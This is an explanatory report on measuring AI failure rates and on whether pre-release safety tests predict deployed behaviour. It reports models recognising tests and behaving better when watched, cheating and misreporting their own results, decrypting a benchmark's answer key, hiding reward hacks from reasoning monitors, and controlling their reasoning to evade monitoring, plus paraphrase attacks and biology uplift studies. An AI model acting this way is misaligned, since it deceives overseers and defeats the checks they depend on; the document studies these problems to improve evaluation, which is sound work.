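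Clinicians read every flagged conversation in the crisis test, but this takes a lot of time at a large scale. A grader with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 300,000 of 30 million harmless conversations, and reading them at one minute each would take 5,000 hours. The network suggests using several AI judges, or prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to correct a much larger set of machine labels.

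Failures that the grader misses are harder to deal with. If the grader catches 90% of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test only rises from 3/n to about 3.3/n. But if it never detects one particular kind of failure, clean tests put no limit on how common that kind is.

### Error bars in evaluation reports

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) made an early case for applying ordinary statistics to language model evaluations to show how precise the results are. Only 16% of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used such statistics to compare results. No similar count seems to exist for the reports that companies publish with new models.

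*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives examples of how evaluators report rare failures. OpenAI ran a deception monitor on its o1 model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts, and the monitor flagged 0.17% of them. With about 170 flagged answers, sampling error alone gives a fairly narrow interval of roughly 0.14% to 0.20%. A study of a model trained not to scheme found no cases of one type of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 930. The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model tried to get around an automatic review in 0.0% of samples. Readers need the number of samples to interpret that figure, because finding no failures in 300 samples is compatible with a rate of up to 1%, while finding none in 300,000 is compatible with a rate of up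 to 1 in 100,000.

The most common formula for an error bar fails in exactly this situation:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If an evaluator sees no failures and estimates the failure rate p as 0, the standard error is also 0, however small the test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses exact binomial bounds instead. Where a model never failed on a type of question within the testing budget, the paper gives the failure rate as between 0 and 5.3 in a million. A company could report such bounds in a system card with almost no extra work.

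### Attackers who try again

Tests drawn from ordinary use estimate how often an average conversation goes wrong, but an attacker needs only one success. If a dangerous request works once in 10,000 attempts, a person who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This comes to 63% after 10,000 attempts and 95% after 30,000.

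*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in five small open-weight models, using 313 harmful requests from StrongReject without any tricks for getting around safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. Across 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest model in the study, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

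Some of these successes may be grading errors. Even if every answer were harmless, a grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would report a harmful answer to 63% of the requests. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that false alarms explain only part of the results, but the exact percentages are reliable only if the grader's false alarm rate is very low.

Attackers can also reword a request. Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million attempts. For one paraphrase of that question, they estimated that it would do so in 19% of attempts. Testers who had tried only the original wording would have concluded that the model almost never gives a harmful answer to this question.

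A useful claim about misuse therefore has to specify the attacker's effort, for example "fewer than 1% of attackers succeed within 100 attempts, including rewordings". A failure rate per conversation, however low, doesn't show how many attackers would succeed if they kept trying.

### Forecasting from small tests

An evaluator can learn more from a prompt by estimating how likely it is to cause a failure than by recording whether it caused one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this likelihood the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for a few hundred prompts and use the highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set.

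Their method relies on a regularity from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. Let q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, it should approximately follow:

−log q(n) = C / nᵏ

The researchers estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then calculate q(n) for a larger n. As an invented example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 causes a failure once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 attempts. The base-10 logarithm of the failure probability, ignoring the minus sign, has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and should fall by a third again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then cause a failure about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once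 in 60.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on prompts asking Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the prompts, was too low 72% of the time. Forecasting too low is more dangerous than forecasting too high because it falsely reassures developers. Their method's average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. In absolute terms, the average error was less than two percentage points, so many of those forecasts probably involved probabilities too small to matter.

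Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because this takes little compute. However, a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment with freely written answers, the researchers correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The forecasts covered sets of prompts at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million conversations a day requires extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales but could not check because generating enough prompts would cost too much. They drew the test prompts and later prompts from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not learn from failed attempts. Because the fit uses only ten prompts, a slightly different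 test set can change the forecast considerably.

### Making failures common enough to count

Estimating a tiny elicitation probability by asking the same question thousands of times is slow. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, and then correct for the alteration by giving each harmful answer a weight:

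weight = probability of the answer from the original model / probability of the answer from the altered model

The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers. In an invented example, the altered model gives 50 harmful answers out of 500, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, an evaluator who sampled 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

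In experiments by Angell and colleagues, the technique needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. It also worked for sycophancy, and its advantage was greatest where the misbehaviour was rare.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate failure rates too low to measure directly by comparing a model before and after safety training. In one example, the model is trained to write programs that compare two secret codes without their running time leaking information. Neither version typically fails in 2,000 runs, so a direct test can't show whether the training helped. The researchers reverse the effect of the training until failures are common, measure how quickly the failure rate changes, and use that to estimate the real model's failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 graded runs, the method could estimate rates down to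 about 1 in 100,000.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. The researchers retrained copies of two small models to make each event more likely. Many of the events were simple, such as whether particular words appeared, so that the researchers could calculate the true probability another way. For the rarest events on the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. If the estimate is one in a billion, the true probability could therefore be about one in 60 million. Such an estimate is imprecise but much more informative than a test of 10,000 conversations that finds no failures.

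These techniques need access to a model's weights or its full word probabilities, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. If the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that the original produces, the estimate will usually be too low, and evaluators may be unable to detect the error from the sample. The estimates also apply only to the prompts the evaluators chose.

### Replaying real conversations

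A developer with an existing product can take test prompts from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, remove information that identifies users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. Automated graders count known kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and a separate automated audit looks for new ones. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model so the researchers can check their forecasts.

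The main trial covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The researchers registered forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards, once they had improved the simulation but before they looked at the results. The table compares five of the revised forecasts, including some of the best and worst, with the observed rates, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast | Actual rate |
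|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about its use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, as the rate did triple. The forecast for emotional reliance was wrong about the direction of change, predicting a slight fall when the rate rose to 2.5 times its previous level. The forecast for the false searches was 21 times too low. Across several models, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

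The replay was clearly better than OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts at predicting large changes. In the 13 cases where the rate of prohibited content changed by at least half, the replay predicted the right direction 12 times and the difficult prompts seven times. But its average score was no better than forecasting no change from the previous model, and it was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed a lot, which is encouraging, although a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

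Most of the large errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real product. When Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of using older conversations, the largest error was a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that better engineering could improve the forecasts. However, the researchers used the same graders before and after the release, so a forecast would still look accurate if the graders missed half of all cases both times.

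The rule of three also applies to replay. After the release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. If detection were perfect, finding no cases would have limited the rate of any one kind to about 4 in a million conversations. The researchers made the more cautious assumption that the audit would reliably notice a kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This raised the limit to about 29 in a million, or nearly 3,000 cases a day at 100 million conversations a day.

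According to OpenAI, replay can measure failure rates as low as about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 100 million messages a day would include 500 failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, much as importance sampling does with answers. A staged release would supply more trials, but real users would experience the failures.

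Companies generally can't share private conversations with outside evaluators, as OpenAI acknowledges. The researchers therefore repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In about 64% of comparisons, the replay correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%. An outside group could use this method to look for large differences between companies' models, but it would be too imprecise to show that a model meets a strict limit.

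## Do pre-deployment results predict behaviour in use?

Running more trials doesn't improve a test's external validity, the degree to which its results hold under real conditions of use. A developer could test 30 million conversations and still learn little about how its product behaves in use if those conversations differ from the ones users have. Test results and real behaviour diverge for four main reasons. The test may differ from the real task, the testers may not bring out everything the model can do, the model may recognise that it is being tested, or someone may have optimised for the measure itself.

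### Answering questions and doing the work

Biology has the best evidence on the first problem, because researchers have measured related skills both at a computer and in a laboratory. Götting and colleagues' Virology Capabilities Test (2025) measures the ability to solve practical problems in virology experiments, and 57 expert virologists helped to develop its 322 multiple-choice questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts on questions matched to their fields. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score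 on the virology test's questions without images more than quadrupled over that period.

These scores describe the model on its own. A risk model also requires an estimate of how much the AI helps a person, which researchers call uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured this for novices working at a computer. On the virology test, novices with ordinary internet access scored 5.1%, while those who also had language models scored 27.7%, above the experts' average. Across all the benchmarks, the gain was a factor of 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure seems to be an odds ratio, because accuracy rose by a smaller factor, from about 5% to just over 17%.

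Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

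The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| What the novices did | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered virology questions at a computer | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Grew cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Completed all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, five without AI and four with it, so the last ratio is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and experts and professional forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the low rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual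 formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

Other results suggest that the models did help somewhat. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded in growing cells about six days earlier. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold benefit on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it uses far more of the data. It also makes a fivefold gain, like the one on the virology questions, look unlikely for laboratory work with these models.

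The participants' chat records help explain the difference. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, and that the benchmark questions use technical terms only an expert would think to type. Some of the skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

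The trial is limited evidence about the models of December 2026. Most of the work took place before GPT-5 became available to the participants in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. That doesn't contradict the trial, which studied weaker models and people with less training. The control group's result will probably stay relevant for longer, because it shows how far novices get with the internet alone. A new trial with the same tasks could show how much the models have changed.

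Asking participants whether the AI helped costs less than running a control group, but their answers may be unreliable. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while the people who had it became less convinced that it did. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's November exercise with Mythos 5.2, in which most participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Those participants had more expertise than those in the trial and may have judged better, but nobody did the same task without AI, so there was no comparison to check their judgement against.

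### Success on average and success every time

Agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and databases, have a different gap between test and use. A benchmark usually reports how often an agent succeeds, while a company that lets an agent issue refunds also needs to know whether it will succeed tomorrow on the task it completed today. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, simulated faults in the tools and asked the agents how confident they were. One of their twelve metrics measures consistency:

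consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. A task that the agent always or never completes scores 1, and a task that it completes half the time scores 0. An agent that completes the same 60% of tasks in every run therefore scores 1, while an agent that completes each task in three runs out of five scores 0.04, although both have 60% accuracy.

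Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Consistency stayed low for all models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many became less accurate when somebody reworded the request. Recent models were better at estimating their chances of success and broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

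The study used one agent design per benchmark, and one benchmark had only 26 usable tasks. The newest models it tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so current models may be more consistent. They still fall short on some real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities.

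Evaluators can narrow the gap between test results and behaviour in use by repeating tasks, varying the wording and testing on real work. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend requiring more reliability from agents that act without supervision. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to a programmer who reviews its code but unacceptable in a system that nobody monitors.

### Weak elicitation

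A capability test measures the best performance the testers managed to get. Solving a hacking task proves that the model can do it, whatever happens in later tests, but a failure may be due to the model, the instructions, the tools or the testers' lack of time. Similarly, the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst possible. In Angell and colleagues' paraphrases, for example, a single rewording could make a harmful answer far more likely.

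Developers can miss an ability because no test for it exists. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is better than all current models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Developers often monitor this text for misbehaviour, so a model that can control it may be harder to monitor. Nobody could have found this ability when the model came out, because researchers had not yet created the benchmark that measures it.

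How hard testers should try to elicit a model's capabilities depends on whose use they want to predict. The novices who scored 27.7% on the virology test with AI did worse than o3 had done alone, although the models and exact questions may have differed. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture for the model to analyse, and those who used the models more were not clearly more successful. An expert's elicitation can therefore overestimate what a typical novice would achieve. It may underestimate what a well-funded team of attackers would achieve, since they can spend months building tools around a model and share whatever works. Users also improve with practice, so an accurate estimate for novices goes out of date.

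Even skilled participants can miss a change in what a model makes possible. Mowshowitz describes the biology results as improving gradually across successive Claude models, and expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' typical mistakes. He doubts that exercises like Anthropic's would detect this in advance.

One remedy is to report how the score changed as the testers worked. In a hypothetical example, a developer must add safeguards once a model solves 50% of a set of tasks, and two models stay below this level.

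| Best score so far | After 1 day | After 5 days | After 10 days | After 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Model B | 20% | 28% | 35% | 43% |

The final scores are similar, but model B gained eight percentage points in the last ten days and model A gained one. A developer that stopped testing model B after 20 days would have little reason to believe that 43% was close to the model's limit. The developer could continue testing or treat the model as if it had reached the threshold. Model A's result is more reassuring, but a new technique could raise its score again. This is one reason to keep a safety margin and to let outside testers try methods that the developer's staff have not considered.

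More testing effort helps less if the model deliberately does badly on a dangerous task, which it might do because it recognises a test and expects a high score to have consequences. Developers now look for this. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

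### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Test scenarios contain many clues, such as implausible company names, tools that return inconsistent data, or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. A model that notices them may behave differently than it would with real users, so its test results may not predict its behaviour in use.

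Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. It found no striking misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Evaluators should be willing to say when their tests are inconclusive, because reporting only the lack of misbehaviour would have sounded like good news.

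Models from several companies show this problem. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar findings by Neo Research for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In December, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reported that OpenAI sees the same tendency in its newer models. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, which gives it evidence beyond formal tests.

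Anthropic has published rates. For Mythos 5.2, it used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the results with those of earlier models:

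| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without the direction and size of the effect, readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit's other results. A model could recognise every test and still behave as it does in ordinary use, a property that cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks for this kind of consistency.

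The possible error depends heavily on how often a model recognises the test. If a is the share of test runs in which it does:

measured rate = a × rate when aware + (1 − a) × rate when unaware

Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts (an invented figure). If the model recognised the test in 43% of them, and this prevented all misbehaviour there, the rate in the remaining 57% would be 2% / 0.57, or 3.5%, which is a moderate correction. If it recognised the test in 95% of transcripts, the corrected rate would be 40%, and the audit would be nearly useless as an estimate of ordinary behaviour. Both calculations assume that the tests a model fails to recognise are otherwise typical, which may be wrong if those tests are simpler or less tempting.

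*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat on a task. In one of two conditions, the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The older model, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 cheated less in both conditions, but its cheating rate also fell much more when it was told about the benchmark.

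This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. The post also describes how easily an evaluator can be misled. Across a larger benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Some of the cases flagged by the automated grader looked at first like grading errors, but on closer reading, the model had misreported the numbers in its own solutions. It also exploited weaknesses in a programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

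Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that in some artificial tests, models misbehave because they follow instructions too literally or play a role. A reader's comment on the paper describes runs in which a model decided that it was in a test of its ability to deceive and should therefore pass. The comment adds that sabotage became less common when the researchers removed phrases such as "sandboxed environment". A developer that assumed awareness always hides problems would correct such results in the wrong direction.

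The Gemini researchers address this problem by making tests more realistic. They adapted the honeypot, a decoy that computer security teams use to attract attackers. In their version, a model doing ordinary work comes across a realistic chance to further a goal of its own, for instance by tampering with the system that monitors its reasoning. A well-behaved model would have no reason to take that chance. OpenAI's replay of past conversations is realistic in another way, because real users wrote the messages.

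Realistic tests become harder to build as models improve, so evaluators also need ways to estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. They can add or remove clues that it is in a test, as peralice did, or dampen the internal activity that represents being in a test and see whether the model behaves worse. The second method may also disturb other parts of the model's behaviour, so evaluators should compare its effect with that of an equally strong disturbance unrelated to tests.

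Developers could also train models to stop mentioning tests. This would make transcripts look better, but the models might still recognise when they are being tested. A training run at Google shows how this can happen with a different behaviour.

### When the measure becomes the target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure can track a property well until somebody optimises the measure. GPT-4o's training on users' approval was one example. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes another from Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected a model's written reasoning during training. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

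The run was small, and none of Google's products used the resulting model. According to Google's safety report, as quoted by Cheng, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Meanwhile, features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might therefore have wrongly concluded that the penalty worked. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model continued to mention hacking about as often as before, so the penalty is a likely cause of the drop in mentions.

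Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and that hacks increased by 26%, as their typical features did. At the start, 89 hacks would have been mentioned in the model's written reasoning and 11 would have been hidden. At the end there would be 126 hacks, with 80 mentioned and 46 hidden. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would show a 10% fall in hacks, even though the total had risen and the number of hidden hacks had quadrupled. The obvious remedy is to keep an indicator used for monitoring out of the training process. Developers also need a second measure that doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself, such as an inspection of the finished code.

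Developers can also improve a safety score without working on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues used standard benchmarks to give each of many models a general capability score, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with it. A company could therefore raise its safety score by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues want benchmark makers to report this correlation and to concentrate on safety properties that do not improve automatically with capability.

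A model that knows more medicine may give fewer dangerous answers, which benefits patients even if the improvement comes from greater capability. But that benefit doesn't support a developer's claim that its safety research caused the improvement. A correlation across models also can't separate the effect of capability from that of time, because companies have improved their models and their safety training in the same years.

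Later results suggest that this varies by property. Desai and colleagues' analysis supports the concern, since accuracy on the bias test BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, larger models were generally better at estimating their own chances of success and at following rules, but often less consistent. A developer could therefore expect a more capable model to bring some improvement in self-estimation and rule-following, but would need to work on consistency separately. Reporting each property beside a general capability score would show readers which properties improve with capability.

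### Contaminated, faulty and saturated benchmarks

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was long one of the main tests of AI coding. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Contamination, where test material leaks into a model's training data or is available during the test, makes a model look more capable, while faulty tests make it look less capable and limit the score it can achieve honestly. If 10% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, for example, a perfect model should score about 90%, and a score of 97% would suggest that the model had memorised wrong answers. Gains near the limit may therefore reflect memorisation more than skill.

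Faulty tests are common enough to affect results. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original tasks in one benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, a simulation of airline customer service. On the 26 sound tasks, the agents looked noticeably better at predicting their own success. Some had been right to be confident but had lost points because the answer key was wrong.

An agent with internet access can find a test's answers while taking it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models search the web for information that is hard to find. Its answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and public code repositories, where a model could come across them by accident. In some cases, Opus 4.6 recognised which benchmark it was taking and deliberately decrypted the stored answers. The score then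 reflected the model's skill at finding an answer key rather than its skill at research. The behaviour was still useful evidence for a risk assessment because it showed an ability that the benchmark was not designed to measure.

Saturation is a particular problem for thresholds because the test can't distinguish between the models that need the closest examination. It also makes a benchmark weaker evidence of safety. If every new model passes a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests, the test may be too easy.

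Evaluators can keep some questions private, write new ones regularly and have experts check the questions that strong models most often fail, in case the answer key is wrong. They can put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in every file so that developers can find the material and exclude it from training. When testing agents, they can block websites that contain the answers and read the logs of unusually good runs. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of each task, with different names, data formats and faults. These changes make results harder to compare over time, so evaluators should run both the old and new versions on a few models before retiring the old one.

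Reports should also identify which questions a model answered. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a later version of the virology test with 279 questions, but leaves out the 172 that need images. Its result is therefore based on 107 questions and is not directly comparable with o3's score on the original test. The report describes the test as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

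### Tests that predicted well

Some pre-release results have carried over to real use. For example, OpenAI replayed old conversations and correctly predicted a sharp rise in lies about tool use. The method used the kind of messages that users send, and it worked best for large changes in behaviours that were common enough to count.

In the laboratory trial, the models helped most with growing cells, for which they gave sound instructions. They gave no clear benefit in assembling DNA, where they made serious mistakes. A test that checked the models' advice on each task separately, using questions phrased as a novice would ask them, might therefore have predicted where they would help. Hong and colleagues noticed this pattern afterwards, so another trial would have to confirm it.

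Sycophancy, which OpenAI had failed to measure in April 2025, may provide the closest match between a simple test and real use. On OpenAI's later test, the two GPT-5 models scored 64% and 72% lower than GPT-4o. In early trials, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, though these groups do not correspond exactly to the two models. Training with a sycophancy score could easily have made the test results too optimistic, but the improvement among real users was at least as large as the test had suggested.

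## How could a standard indicator system guide research and release?

With a standard indicator system, every developer would measure the same things in the same way and know in advance what follows from a bad result. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run such a system, the Reactor Oversight Process, for the country's nuclear power plants since 2000.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

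Plant operators report 16 public indicators every quarter, and the NRC gives each result a colour. According to the NRC's *ROP Framework*, green means performance is within the expected range. White means it is outside that range but the plant still meets its safety objectives. Yellow means a minimal loss of safety margin, and red means a significant one.

One indicator counts unplanned scrams, which are sudden shutdowns of the reactor. A scram need not harm anyone, but it disturbs the plant and puts demands on its safety systems. The NRC adjusts the count for running time:

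scram rate = unplanned scrams in the past four quarters × 7,000 / hours the reactor was critical

The NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone* rates reactors by their number of unplanned scrams (rapid shutdowns) per 7,000 critical hours, which are hours spent sustaining a chain reaction. That is about a year's normal operation. A rate of 3 or below is green, above 3 is white, above 6 is yellow and above 25 is red. The Callaway reactor in Missouri had three unplanned scrams in 2020. Three scrams in 7,000 hours would still be green, but three in 6,000 hours give a rate of 3.5. GlobalSpec reports that the NRC moved Callaway to closer oversight because it had run for fewer hours than usual.

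Another indicator measures emergency readiness as the percentage of tasks in drills, exercises and real events that staff performed accurately and on time over the past eight quarters. A result below 90% is white and one below 70% is yellow. The indicator has no red band, presumably because the NRC omits a limit when it cannot tie an indicator directly to risk data.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC set the limit between green and white where 95% of reactors were already on the green side, and based the higher limits largely on increased risk. For emergency power systems, the three limits are estimated increases of one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 in the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, so each limit represents ten times as much added risk as the one before.

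NRC inspectors check the operators' figures and examine what the indicators miss. They rate their own findings using the same four colours. The Action Matrix, a table in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), then determines the response.

| Results | Main response |
|---|---|
| All green | Routine inspections |
| White results | The operator analyses the causes, and the NRC inspects that analysis |
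| One yellow | The NRC inspects more widely and considers whether the plant's safety culture contributed |
| Several yellow or one red | Outsiders assess the safety culture, the operator meets the NRC's commissioners, and the NRC may issue orders, including a shutdown |
| Unacceptable performance overall | The NRC orders a shutdown |

Some of the smaller rules are just as useful. Only the NRC's executive director can approve a departure from the table, and the director must inform the commissioners. If an indicator returns to green before the follow-up inspection is complete, the NRC keeps the matter open. An operator that finds a white-level problem itself can stay in the top row, which gives it a reason to look for problems.

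It helps to decide beforehand how to respond to poor indicator results, as a case from Arizona shows. When indicators and inspections first pointed to a decline at one plant, its owner blamed isolated events and statistical anomalies, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011). The poor results brought more inspectors, who found more "isolated occurrences", and the owner eventually replaced the plant's senior managers. An AI developer under pressure to release a model could easily make the same excuses.

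AI regulators could copy the short list of indicators, the published results, the checks by inspectors and the table of responses, but they could not set limits in the same way. The 95% rule works for a large group of similar reactors with decades of records. AI has only a few leading developers, they replace their models within months, and a practice that nearly all of them share may still be unsafe. The higher nuclear limits depend on risk models that engineers can check against the failure records of pumps and generators. The nuclear indicators also describe plants that are already licensed and running, while an AI system needs a decision before release as well as monitoring afterwards.

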